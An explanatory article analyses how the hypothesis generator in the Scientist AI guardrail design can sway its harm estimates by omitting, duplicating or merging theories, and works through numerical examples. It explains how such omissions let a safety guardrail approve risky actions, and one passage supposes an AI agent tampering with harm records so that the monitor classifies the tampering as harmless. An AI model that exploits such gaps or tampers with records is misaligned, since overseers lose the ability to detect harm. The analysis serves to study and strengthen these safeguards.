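# How a theory generator influences conclusions through the hypotheses it proposes or omits

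## The generator, the scorer and the posterior

A theory generator is the component of a reasoning system that proposes candidate explanations for a body of data. A separate component, the scorer, works out how probable each candidate is. Some AI designs divide scientific reasoning in this way, and the best known is the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) revised it. The system is meant to answer questions honestly, including whether an action would do harm, without pursuing goals of its own. It is being developed by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio.

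Separating the generator from the scorer lets a system propose theories freely and still judge them strictly. But the scorer evaluates only the theories that the generator proposes, so leaving one out can change the conclusion even when every score is correct.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior, prediction

Here, a theory, or hypothesis, is a candidate explanation precise enough to assign probabilities to observations. Bayesian reasoning starts from two numbers for each theory. The prior is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability the theory assigns to the observed data. The posterior is calculated by multiplying each theory's prior by its likelihood, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

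Suppose a chemical reactor's thermometer spiked on each of the last two days that the plant ran at full load. The thermometer may be faulty and the reactor fine, or a cooling pipe may be partly blocked. Faulty thermometers are more common than blocked pipes, so that theory starts out much more probable. But a faulty thermometer would produce spikes at any time and would match the full-load days only by luck, whereas a blocked pipe would produce this pattern.

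| | Faulty thermometer | Blocked pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the spikes | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Posterior | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of dangerous overheating at full load tomorrow | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The plant manager wants one number for tomorrow, but the theories predict different ones. The Bayesian answer is the average of their predictions, weighted by the posterior: 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.184, or about 18%. This average is the posterior prediction, which textbooks call the posterior predictive.

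Bengio and colleagues (2025) use a similar case to argue for averaging. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, they want the system to report the combined probability of harm rather than pick one explanation arbitrarily. They point out that ordinary training methods allow a neural network to put all its probability on one explanation, because doing so doesn't worsen its fit to the training data. A guardrail, which blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, relies on the average to detect the risk. With a threshold of 5%, it would block tomorrow's run.

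The priors in the reactor example come from experience with thermometers and pipes. For theories in general, the 2025 design bases the prior on simplicity. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, and in the standard version each additional bit halves it. Long theories are still considered, but they have to fit the data much better than short ones to reach the same posterior.

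### Why something must choose the candidates

The theories that might explain a large body of scientific data are too numerous to list. A theory may be any passage of prose, mathematics or code, of any length, and there are more than 10³⁰ strings of just 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters. The preference for short theories reduces the number of long ones to consider, but it doesn't identify which short ones fit the data.

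Exact Bayesian inference requires summing over all the hypotheses. It also requires summing over everything the question leaves open, which statisticians call marginalization. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass. The probability that rain wets the grass is easy to state, but inferring rain from wet grass requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and any other possible cause. Both Scientist AI papers acknowledge that the exact calculation is infeasible at scale.

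So a neural network has to predict which theories are likely to be good. The 2025 paper favours generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which train a network to produce objects with a frequency proportional to some reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained network would produce each theory with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. Training needs only that product for each theory, not the sum over all theories, which makes the method practical. For example, one can calculate the 0.12 for the blocked pipe without having thought of the faulty thermometer.

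If each product depends only on its own theory, every product on a list can be correct without revealing whether any theories are missing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compare the search for theories to a search for mountains by someone with poor sight and an altimeter, where height stands for probability. Reasoning and luck will help, but unless the searcher stands on every spot, "there is never any guarantee that they will find all of them". Bengio and colleagues say the same of human science, which therefore remains provisional.

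They also give a reason for some optimism. The Bayesian training objective pushes the network to cover every plausible theory, whereas the usual objectives require only one. A missing theory therefore means that training fell short, and more computation should make such omissions rarer, though how rare has to be measured.

### The Scientist AI in 2025 and in 2026

The February 2025 design consists of a world model, which is the generator, and an inference machine. The world model uses a set of observations to sample theories in the form of causal models, which are statements in ordinary or formal language joined by cause-and-effect links. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories and weighted by each theory's posterior probability. It keeps no memory between queries.

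The world model and the inference machine are not fully separate. Samples from the world model also serve as synthetic training data for the inference machine. The likelihood of the data under a large theory is too hard to calculate exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to estimate it. Still, the world model mainly proposes theories, and the inference machine mainly supplies the probabilities.

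The 2026 revision centres on a component called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In the example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns a probability of 0.05 to "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". The Predictor's training data distinguish claims from facts. A web page asserting that the Earth accelerates upwards enters the data as a record that a certain society made that assertion. The assertion itself becomes a latent statement, meaning one whose truth nobody observes but which helps explain what people do observe.

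The Predictor runs alone when a quick answer is enough, but for a more considered answer it works with an Explainer, which is the generator in this version. The Explainer samples a small set of latent statements relevant to the query, the Predictor supplies their truth values, and the system averages its answer over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch, proposed as a latent statement, can justify far more confidence than a direct guess from the axioms.

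They describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". This is partly right, because a latent statement is either true or false, so a Predictor with perfect probabilities would produce the same average whichever statements it received. The Explainer is useful because the Predictor is imperfect, and for the same reason the Explainer's choice of statements can matter. The training target, the ideal posterior, covers every causal model because the 2026 definition of the prior gives each one a probability above zero. Omissions enter only when that posterior is approximated.

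### What exists so far

Most of this has been specified but not demonstrated. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited work in which neural networks generated causal models and sampled them roughly in line with the posterior. Those theories were confined to one domain and short enough for a network much smaller than those used in frontier AI. They left open whether the methods would scale.

The 2026 paper consists of definitions, requirements, proofs and informal argument. Bengio and colleagues state what the step that marks claims with their sources must achieve, but they don't offer a completed algorithm for it. They prove accuracy results that hold in the limit of ample data and computation, and leave empirical validation to future work. In its plain-language account, LawZero acknowledges that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

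In May 2026 Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI*, described building the system as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. None of these documents contains a measurement of how often an Explainer leaves out a statement that matters, so for now readers can assess the generator only as a plan.

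### The claim that the generator need not be neutral

Fornasiere and colleagues hold that only the estimator, their name for the scorer, "must be a paragon of neutrality", and that the generator need not meet the same safety standard. In their view, it does not matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally and the generator can do nothing without the estimator's approval. They describe this arrangement as part of a long tradition of pairing untrusted provers with trusted verifiers.

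The argument is persuasive when the generator proposes bad hypotheses. Suppose it offers the reactor's manager an elaborate story in which solar storms cause the spikes. The story has a tiny prior and explains the full-load pattern no better than chance, so correct scoring gives it almost no weight in the average. An eloquent case for running the plant at full load also gets little weight if the evidence is against it. Fanciful proposals therefore do little harm beyond wasting some computation.

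A problem arises when the generator fails to propose a good theory. Fornasiere and colleagues liken the estimator to a court that impartially evaluates the charges the police bring. Although such a court can acquit an innocent defendant, it cannot convict someone the police never charge. They also say that if two rival theories, A and B, fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI would accept the ambiguity and average across both. That is the right response, but it requires the generator to have proposed both theories. If B is missing, the same averaging gives A's answer, with the confidence A assigns to it.

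The Predictor of 2026 can answer without the Explainer, so a missing statement need not ruin an answer. But Fornasiere and colleagues want predictions to pass through the causal structure that the generator writes out, because this bottleneck would make it harder to hide goals in the estimator. A tighter bottleneck would make predictions depend more on what the generator includes, so omissions would matter more.

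The safety theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training yields a Predictor whose coordinated errors cause a serious harm. Bengio and colleagues expressly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes that stem from too little data or computation. An overlooked theory can easily be such a mistake, so the theorem may not cover the harm that results from it.

### What influence means

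"Influence" may suggest a motive, and the definition needed here leaves motive out. Take one body of data and one question. Give every theory its correct prior, its correct likelihood and its correct prediction. Work out the answer from all the theories, and then again from the proposed set alone, which is the set of theories that the generator has put forward and the scorer has weighed. The generator's influence on that question is the difference:

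influence = (answer from the proposed set) − (answer from all theories)

Suppose the generator in the reactor example proposes the faulty thermometer but omits the blocked pipe. The thermometer theory's product is still 0.08, but the total is now also 0.08, so the theory's posterior becomes 0.08 ÷ 0.08 = 1. The estimated chance of overheating drops from 18.4% to 1%, which makes the generator's influence −17.4 percentage points. The guardrail, with its 5% threshold, now lets the run go ahead. Checking the one score on the list would not reveal the omission, because that score is correct.

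A generator can influence a conclusion this way without anyone intending it. One generator might miss the blocked pipe because its training records contained few blocked pipes, another because its search stopped at the first plausible idea, and a third because a saboteur had altered it. All three omissions have the same effect on tomorrow's decision, because the calculation doesn't include their causes. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy and for predicting whether the next omission will push the conclusion in the same direction.

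Influence measures distance from the full posterior, not from the truth, and the full posterior can be wrong when the data are thin or the priors are poor. If the thermometer really is faulty, 1% was the better forecast, even though the omission moved the answer 17.4 points away from what the evidence supported.

Assuming that all the scores are correct is an idealisation, since real scorers make errors. The assumption separates errors caused by the scorer misjudging a theory from errors caused by the list leaving theories out. The full list is also an idealisation, and nobody can compute the generator's influence exactly outside small examples. An assessor can, however, add a theory that the generator omitted, have the scorer score the longer list, and measure how much the answer changes.

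## Calculating how far an omission moves a prediction

A generator's influence on a prediction depends on how much probability the omitted theories would have in the full posterior, and on how much their predictions differ from those of the theories it proposed. Simple algebra relates these two quantities and shows that a small omission can do real damage even when a larger one would be harmless.

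### The omission identity

Let m be the omitted mass, the share of the full posterior that belongs to theories outside the proposed set. Let p be the full prediction, such as the probability of harm averaged over all theories. Let p_S be the average prediction of the proposed theories and p_O that of the omitted ones, each weighted by the posterior within its own group.

In the weighted average that gives p, the posteriors of the proposed theories add up to 1 − m, so those theories contribute (1 − m) times p_S. The omitted theories contribute m times p_O. Together:

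p = (1 − m) · p_S + m · p_O

Subtracting p_S from both sides gives the error that the omission causes:

p − p_S = m · (p_O − p_S)

The influence defined earlier is this error with its sign reversed. For the blocked pipe in the reactor example, the formula gives 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.01) = 0.174, the same 17.4 points as before.

### Four theories about a dam

Suppose the operator of an earth dam wants to raise the water level, although seepage through the dam has been increasing. The increase might come from heavy rain, a faulty gauge, or a clogged drain. It might also come from internal erosion, in which water carries soil out from inside the dam.

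| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a serious leak if the level rises | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Faulty gauge | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Clogged drain | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Internal erosion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The last column adds up to 0.16, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the plan. If the generator never proposes internal erosion, the estimate falls to 0.070 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.078, which is about half the correct figure but still high enough to block the plan. If the generator also misses the clogged drain, the estimate falls to 0.010 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.014, and the guardrail lets the operator raise the water, although the scorer has made no mistake in either case.

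Other omissions from the same list have quite different effects:

| Omitted | m | Estimate from the rest | Change from 0.160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 0.1 | 0.078 | −0.082 |
| Clogged drain | 0.2 | 0.125 | −0.035 |
| Heavy rain | 0.4 | 0.260 | +0.100 |
| Clogged drain and internal erosion | 0.3 | 0.014 | −0.146 |
| Heavy rain and internal erosion | 0.5 | 0.132 | −0.028 |

The clogged drain is twice as probable as internal erosion, yet leaving it out moves the prediction less than half as far, because its own prediction is closer to the average of the others. Leaving out heavy rain makes the system too cautious. Leaving out both heavy rain and internal erosion changes the prediction least, even though it is the largest omission, with half the posterior. Heavy rain implies a low risk and internal erosion a high one, and their average prediction of 0.188 is close to the 0.132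 predicted by the remaining theories.

So neither the number of missing theories nor their combined probability determines how much an omission matters. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) similarly concludes that the effect of using a wrong statistical model "can range from non-existent to profound", depending on how the model is wrong and which quantity the scientist cares about.

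### How large the error can be

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the error can't exceed m. Knowing p_S gives tighter bounds on the full prediction, which must lie between (1 − m) · p_S, if the omitted theories rule out the harm, and (1 − m) · p_S + m, if they make it certain. When p_S is near zero, including the omitted theories can therefore barely lower the prediction but can raise it by nearly m.

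This matters most when a guardrail approves something. With the dam estimate of 0.014 and the threshold of 0.05, the full probability is certain to stay within the threshold only if m is at most (0.05 − 0.014) ÷ (1 − 0.014), or about 0.036. The proposed theories would need to hold more than 96% of the full posterior, but in the example they held 70%.

A stricter threshold requires a more complete list. We can guarantee that a risk is below one in a million, whatever the omitted theories predict, only if the omitted mass is also below one in a million. That seems very hard to establish for a generator that searches an enormous space of theories. A weaker guarantee might be possible if the omitted theories resemble the proposed ones, but that is a claim about p_O and needs its own evidence.

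The limit of m applies only to probabilities. For money or lives lost, the error can be as large as m times the range of possible losses. For example, a missing theory with 1% of the posterior that predicts a $1 billion loss adds about $10 million to the expected loss.

### Why comparing the proposed theories doesn't help

When theories are omitted, the scorer divides by a smaller total, so every remaining posterior grows by the same factor, 1 ÷ (1 − m), where m is the combined posterior of the omitted theories. Omitting the clogged drain and internal erosion makes that factor 1.43. Heavy rain rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and the faulty gauge from 0.30 to 0.43, and their ratio stays at four to three.

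A reviewer who compared the two theories again would therefore find nothing wrong, because the error is in the absolute confidence in each theory, which the comparison doesn't test.

Collecting more data doesn't change this. Each new observation multiplies a theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, which doesn't depend on the other theories on the list. The ratio between the weights of heavy rain and the faulty gauge would change in the same way with or without internal erosion on the list.

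### More data when the true theory is missing

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the generator proposes only two theories, a bias of 0.5 and a bias of 0.6. The three biases, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, have equal priors. The table shows what happens if exactly 70% of flips land heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Share of 0.6 among the two proposed | Omitted mass m | Predicted chance of heads, two theories | Predicted chance of heads, all three |
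|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 7 | 65% | 45% | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 70 | 99.8% | 90% | 0.600 | 0.690 |
| 1,000 | 700 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.600 | 0.700 |

After 100 tosses, the system assigns 99.8% probability to a false theory, the bias of 0.6. If the omitted theory were included, it would have about 90% of the posterior probability, and the bias of 0.6 would have about 10%. The error from the omission has grown from 5 points to 9.

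The system's forecast improved from 15 points below the true rate to 10 points below, because 0.6 is closer to that rate than 0.5. The forecast can't get any closer, but the system's certainty keeps growing.

The general result dates back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), which studied what happens to a posterior when all the candidates may be false. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of candidates, called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but otherwise it may contain several candidates, and the posterior may never settle on one of them.

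The candidates that survive are those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is a measure of how badly a theory predicts the data that the truth produces. For each observation, take the logarithm of the probability the truth gives it divided by the probability the theory gives it, then average over the observations that the truth generates. For the coin and a theory with bias θ:

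divergence = 0.7 · ln(0.7 ÷ θ) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 ÷ (1 − θ))

This divergence is about 0.022 for a bias of 0.6 and 0.082 for a bias of 0.5. On average, each toss moves the log odds towards 0.6 by the difference, about 0.061. After 100 tosses they have moved by about 6.07, which means odds of about 432 to 1. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove more generally that support for inferior candidates shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the difference in divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the posterior also concentrates near the closest candidates in far richer families of theories.

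A theory that starts with too low a prior gains weight whenever it predicts better than its rivals, but a theory missing from the list has no weight to update. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally can't repair a wrong model.

### Certainty by luck

Sometimes two false theories are equally close to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo give an example, which they credit to Berk, of a fair coin and two theories that put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. The odds therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up, and a lead of five already gives odds of 243 to 1.

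In 100 tosses of a fair coin, a lead of ten for heads or tails is unremarkable, and it produces odds of about 59,000 to 1 for one false theory over the other. As the tosses continue, the lead keeps switching sides and has no maximum size, so the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other. If the two theories predicted different amounts of harm, the guardrail's decision would depend on when someone asked for it.

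*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same false confidence, along with a worse case from Grünwald and Langford (2007). An infinite-dimensional model can contain so many bad candidates that the posterior keeps most of its weight on some bad candidate forever, though which one keeps changing. By contrast, Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point even if the model is wrong.

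### When the data don't test the question

In the coin example, the data and the question were about the same thing, so the false theory that fit the data best also gave the better forecast. But a guardrail often requires a prediction about something the data don't cover.

Suppose three theories about a machine predict that 50%, 60% and 70% of its pressure readings will be high, so they fit the readings just as the three biases fit the tosses. Their estimates of the chance of an accident are 20%, 1% and 30% respectively. The third theory is true, but the generator omits it. Before any readings, the other two give an average risk of 10.5%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the machine. After 100 readings, 70 of them high, nearly all the weight has moved to the theory that predicts 60%. The estimated risk drops to 1%, and the guardrail no longer blocks the machine. If the generator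 had included all three theories, the estimate would have risen from 17% to 27%.

Here the extra data made the decision worse because they favoured the theory that best matched the pressure readings, and so also favoured that theory's accident forecast.

The guarantees in the Scientist AI literature depend on the true theory not being omitted. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives upper bounds on the probability of harm, all of which require the true theory to have a prior above zero. The paper notes that if the true theory is absent, the posterior goes instead to the theories closest to it in relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). The 2026 Scientist AI design formally requires the class under consideration to contain at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by pointing out that theories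 may use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. The argument is reasonable for the class as a whole, but it does not ensure that the correct model will reach the short list that the system actually averages.

These results assume a fixed list of theories, but a generator that keeps proposing theories may find the missing one late. If it proposed a bias of 0.7 after the hundredth toss, the scorer would immediately give that theory 90%. The data can also show that every theory on the list fits badly, provided that someone checks each theory against the data as well as against its rivals. A coin with a bias of 0.6 would give 70 or more heads in 100 tosses about one time in forty, and 700 or more in 1,000 tosses less than once in a billion. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends such checks and regards them as a step outside Bayesian updating. The checks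 don't help when the omitted theory and a proposed one fit the past data equally well, as all four explanations of the dam's seepage might.

### Counting one theory several times

A generator can also distort the answer by proposing the same theory more than once. Suppose theories A and B each have a posterior of 50%. The generator states B once and A in eight wordings, and the scorer correctly gives every statement a probability of 50%. If the system then treats the nine statements as competing theories, it divides each score by the sum of all nine. A's wordings together get 8/9 of the weight, or 89%, and B gets 11%.

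Each score is right, but adding them up wrongly assumes that only one of the statements can be true. In the dam example, listing the heavy-rain theory in eight wordings would raise the total weight from 1 to 3.8 and lower the estimated chance of a leak from 16% to 4.9%. The guardrail would then allow the plan, even though all four theories are on the list.

The 2025 design's standard prior favors short theories, which gives some protection against counting the same theory several times. A wording ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight, so copies that much longer hardly count. But eight wordings of the same length would each count in full.

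A version of this problem occurs in GFlowNets, which Bengio and colleagues favour for generating theories. These networks build an object step by step, and different steps may lead to the same object. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) gives the example of a graph with three nodes, where attaching a fourth node to any of the three produces the same four-node graph. If training treats the three attachments as distinct, the flow towards that graph, which governs how often the network builds it, becomes three times too large.

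*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) finds that uncorrected GFlowNets produce highly symmetric graphs too rarely and symmetric fragments too often, which matters to chemists who use these networks to search for molecules. It proposes rescaling the reward to correct this, and its experiments suggest that doing so removes the bias. The correction relies on the exact mathematical definition of when two graphs are the same. But *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* concludes that equivalent steps have no efficient standard form, so a program has to list them all.

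### Deciding which theories are the same

The obvious remedy is to merge duplicates before adding up the weights, but this is much harder for theories in prose or code than for graphs. No general procedure can decide whether two computer programs always behave alike, and ordinary language has no exact definition of sameness. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that many programs can express one causal model, and that equivalence can be subtle and "must be learned". In their example, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds in one model, and the pounds determine the kilograms in another. The two are different causal models, but nothing can distinguish them.

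Many pairs of theories fall between duplicates and rivals. A chemical theory may agree closely with the quantum physics it approximates, but only for certain substances and conditions. Whether to count them as one theory or two depends on the question being asked.

Whether to merge theories that make the same predictions also depends on where the priors came from. In the 2024 paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. Each possible string counted as a theory, and Bengio and colleagues point out that different strings may predict the same rewards. The experiment drew the true string at random, so a pattern of rewards that two strings produce was twice as likely as a pattern that only one produces. It would therefore have been a mistake to merge the two strings and give them the prior of one. But wording the heavy-rain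 theory in eight ways doesn't make heavy rain more likely.

A system that merges hypotheses too readily to remove duplicates can end up omitting one. Suppose it decides that the clogged drain and internal erosion both mean that water is moving inside the dam. It adds their posteriors together, to 0.3, and keeps the drain's 30% chance of a leak. The estimate drops from 16% to 10% because internal erosion's prediction of a 90% chance of a leak is lost. If the system discards the posterior for internal erosion as a duplicate instead of adding it, the estimate falls to 7.8%, the same as if the generator had never proposed internal erosion.

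Merging theories that agree on all the data so far can be dangerous, as a pair of theories in the 2024 paper shows. In one theory, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, and in the other, it means that someone has recorded harm. While the recording works properly, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their probabilities. Their predictions differ only when the recording fails, for instance because an AI agent has tampered with it. A system that had merged the theories and kept the one about records would classify the tampering as harmless.

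## Finding the points where the generator decides

The calculations so far treated the generator's output as one list of theories competing for probability. In the Scientist AI designs, the generator also makes several other choices, some long before anyone asks a question. A good scorer makes some of these choices harmless but can't detect others, and some choices made during training affect how good the scorer becomes.

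### Rival theories and rival meanings of harm

In the 2025 design, the generator determines which causal theories receive posterior probability. If it omits a theory, that theory's share goes to the others, and scoring them more carefully can't correct this. Naming the missing theory can help, because Bengio and colleagues allow a question to assume a particular theory, and the inference machine then answers from that theory instead of averaging. The reactor's manager could ask for the chance of overheating if a cooling pipe is blocked, and a well-trained scorer would answer 30%. But she would have to think of the pipe herself, and she would still need to know how likely a blockage is. If she asked that too, the answer would be an average over the generator's theories, none of which involves a blocked pipe.

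Adding the blocked pipe to the list on the day may not be enough either. The inference machine is a neural network that learns during training to produce the weighted average in a single step. This is called amortized inference, because most of the computation is done in advance. The quick answers therefore reflect the theories that the generator proposed during training.

The generator also influences what counts as harm. When the system serves as a guardrail, the generator supplies plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and the inference machine estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them. Suppose the rule is not to damage a river, and the generator's only interpretation is that nobody may kill the fish. If a plan has a 1% chance of killing fish and a 40% chance of drying out a wetland downstream, the guardrail's estimate is 1%. The estimate would be at least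 40% if the generator had also supplied an interpretation that covered harm to the wetland.

Leaving out a theory can move an average up or down, as the heavy-rain theory did in the dam example. Leaving an interpretation out of an "at least one" test can only lower the estimate and make the guardrail more permissive. Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe averaging the risk over interpretations, in which case an omission could raise or lower the estimate. Under both rules, the scorer evaluates the plan only against the interpretations it receives, so it doesn't consider the wetland if the generator leaves it out.

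### Statements chosen for a single question

In the 2026 design, the generator chooses latent statements for each query. The Explainer may also propose a structure, such as a chain or a graph, that determines which statements' probabilities depend on which others. The Predictor draws a truth value for each statement from its own probabilities and answers the question as if those values were correct. The system then averages the answers over repeated draws and different sets of statements.

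Bengio and colleagues also use the Explainer in training, where it supplies statements for the Predictor to learn about. At run time, the Explainer controls only the statements and their structure, and the Predictor supplies every probability. Whether the choice of statements matters then depends on whether the Predictor is coherent, meaning that all its probabilities could come from one consistent distribution.

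Write Q for the Predictor's probabilities in a given context, H for the harm and z for a statement that the Explainer proposes. With enough draws, the average answer approaches:

answer through z = Q(z) · Q(H | z) + Q(not z) · Q(H | not z)

If Q is coherent, the first term is the probability that H and z are both true, and the second is the probability that H is true and z is false. Exactly one of these cases holds whenever H is true, so by the law of total probability the two terms add up to Q(H), whatever statement z is.

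The proof extends to several statements. A set of k statements has 2ᵏ possible combinations of truth values, and exactly one of them is right, so the probabilities of H together with each combination again add up to Q(H).

We can now calculate the Explainer's influence at run time:

influence of z = (answer through z) − Q(H)

This is zero for a coherent Predictor. For any other Predictor, it is the amount by which the Predictor's probabilities violate the law of total probability for that question and statement, which is exactly how far the Explainer can move the answer.

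The proof assumes that the calculation allows each statement to depend on all the earlier ones. If a graph leaves out some of those links, the Explainer can influence even a coherent Predictor. Suppose two pumps share a power supply, so they always fail together. Each has a 10% chance of failing, and a flood follows if both fail, so the chance of a flood is 10%. If the Explainer proposes both failures as statements but no link between them, the calculation multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 and gives 1%.

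Coherence also doesn't imply accuracy. A coherent Predictor might assign zero probability to any city having lead pipes. It would then underestimate lead poisoning by the same amount whatever the Explainer proposed, so the error would come entirely from the Predictor.

### Two statements, two answers

Suppose a water company wants to switch disinfectants, which can cause old pipes to release lead. A guardrail blocks the switch if the estimated chance of dangerous lead levels is above 0.05. The Explainer might propose a statement about the season or one about the pipes:

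| Statement | Chance it is true | Risk if true | Risk if false | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switch happens in a cold month | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03 |
| Many homes have lead pipes | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185 |

The guardrail allows the switch if the Explainer mentions the season and blocks it if the Explainer mentions the pipes. If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.12, the Explainer's influence is −0.09 in the first case and +0.065 in the second.

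Changing the chances in the second column can't resolve the contradiction. An average of 0.02 and 0.04 can't exceed 0.04, whatever the chance of a cold month, and an average of 0.50 and 0.05 can't be less than 0.05. At least one of the four risks must therefore be wrong. One possible cause is that the Predictor, when given the season, takes too little account of what the city's pipes might be made of.

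How often the Explainer proposes each statement also matters, because the system averages over the proposals. If a share s of the samples concerns the pipes and the rest concern the season, the answer is 0.03 + 0.155 · s. The guardrail blocks the switch only if more than about 13% of samples concern the pipes, so the switch still goes ahead if the Explainer proposes the pipes one time in ten, even though it has not omitted them.

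Fornasiere and colleagues describe the generator as directing attention to relevant features of the world, so it matters how relevance is measured. The 2025 paper suggests training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its answer. Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty, on which a fair coin toss scores one bit. Under the Predictor's risks, an average of 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the harm remains once the season is known, compared with 0.50 bits once the state of the pipes is known. An Explainer that minimized the remaining uncertainty would choose the season, and the guardrail would allow the switch.

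This preference would do no harm if the Predictor were coherent, because both statements would give the same answer. When the Predictor is incoherent, the preference favours statements that lead to confident answers. Most actions carry a low estimated risk, so those answers will often be that the action is safe.

The fixed threshold of 0.05 is a simplification. The 2026 guardrail calculates the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), both for releasing an answer and for withholding it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. Because the two cases are separate queries, the Explainer could propose different statements for each. If it proposed the statement about the pipes for one and the statement about the season for the other, the log-odds would differ by about 2 even if releasing the answer had no effect on the harm. If the statements were swapped,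 this difference could hide a real increase. Using the same statements for both queries would remove this source of error.

### Whether the Predictor can correct the choice

Bengio and colleagues design the training objective to penalize contradictions of this kind. An argument that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should conflict with the Predictor's other probabilities, and training should reduce that conflict. In the limit, the Predictor matches the ideal posterior, which is coherent, and the choice of statements no longer matters. But Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution, and they call its fast answers "potentially incoherent".

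Removing the Explainer's influence altogether would also remove most of its value, because it can only improve on the direct answer by leading to a different one. The gap between 0.03 and 0.185 shows that something is wrong, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

Comparing answers obtained through different statements is therefore a useful check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. But if the Predictor makes the same mistake in every comparison, the answers will agree and the check will miss it. Someone also has to think of the statement about pipes before the system can compare it with the one about the season.

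### What the scorer learns from

Fornasiere and colleagues rely on the estimator to keep a partial generator in check. This works best if the estimator learns to judge independently of the generator, but in both designs it learns partly from what the generator proposes.

The 2025 design trains the inference machine on simulated data. The world model samples a theory and values for its variables, and the inference machine practises answering questions about the simulated case. Bengio and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo, which could learn from any number of simulated games because the rules of Go fit on a page of code. They expect simulation to be especially valuable for rare and dangerous situations, which real data seldom cover.

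If the Go simulator lacked the rule against immediately recreating the previous position, a network could play millions of games on it and still misjudge every position in which that rule matters. Further games would only make it better at the wrong game. Similarly, more computation brings the inference machine closer to the averages that the proposed theories imply, but it can't make up for a theory that no simulation includes. The design also allows training on real data, which can help, but such data are scarcest for the rare dangers that the simulations are supposed to cover.

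Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to underrate theories that require a lot of computation when it estimates likelihoods. Such theories often assign high probability to only a few detailed outcomes, which a rough approximation may miss. In their example, chemistry can score higher than quantum physics on large molecules because nobody can work out what the physics predicts. Favoring chemistry in that case is a sensible compromise when the aim is a usable prediction.

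A theory absent from training could be at a similar disadvantage, even if it took little compute to use. In the reactor example, suppose an assessor notices that the blocked pipe was omitted and adds it. The correct likelihood is 0.6, but the scorer was not trained on blocked pipes and estimates 0.1, the same as for the faulty thermometer.

| | Posterior of blocked pipe | Estimated chance of overheating |
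|---|---|---|
| Blocked pipe omitted | – | 1% |
| Added, likelihood estimated at 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.8% |
| Added, correct likelihood of 0.6 | 0.6 | 18.4% |

Adding the theory recovers only a third of the missing risk. An assessor who measured the generator's influence with this test would get 5.8 points instead of 17.4.

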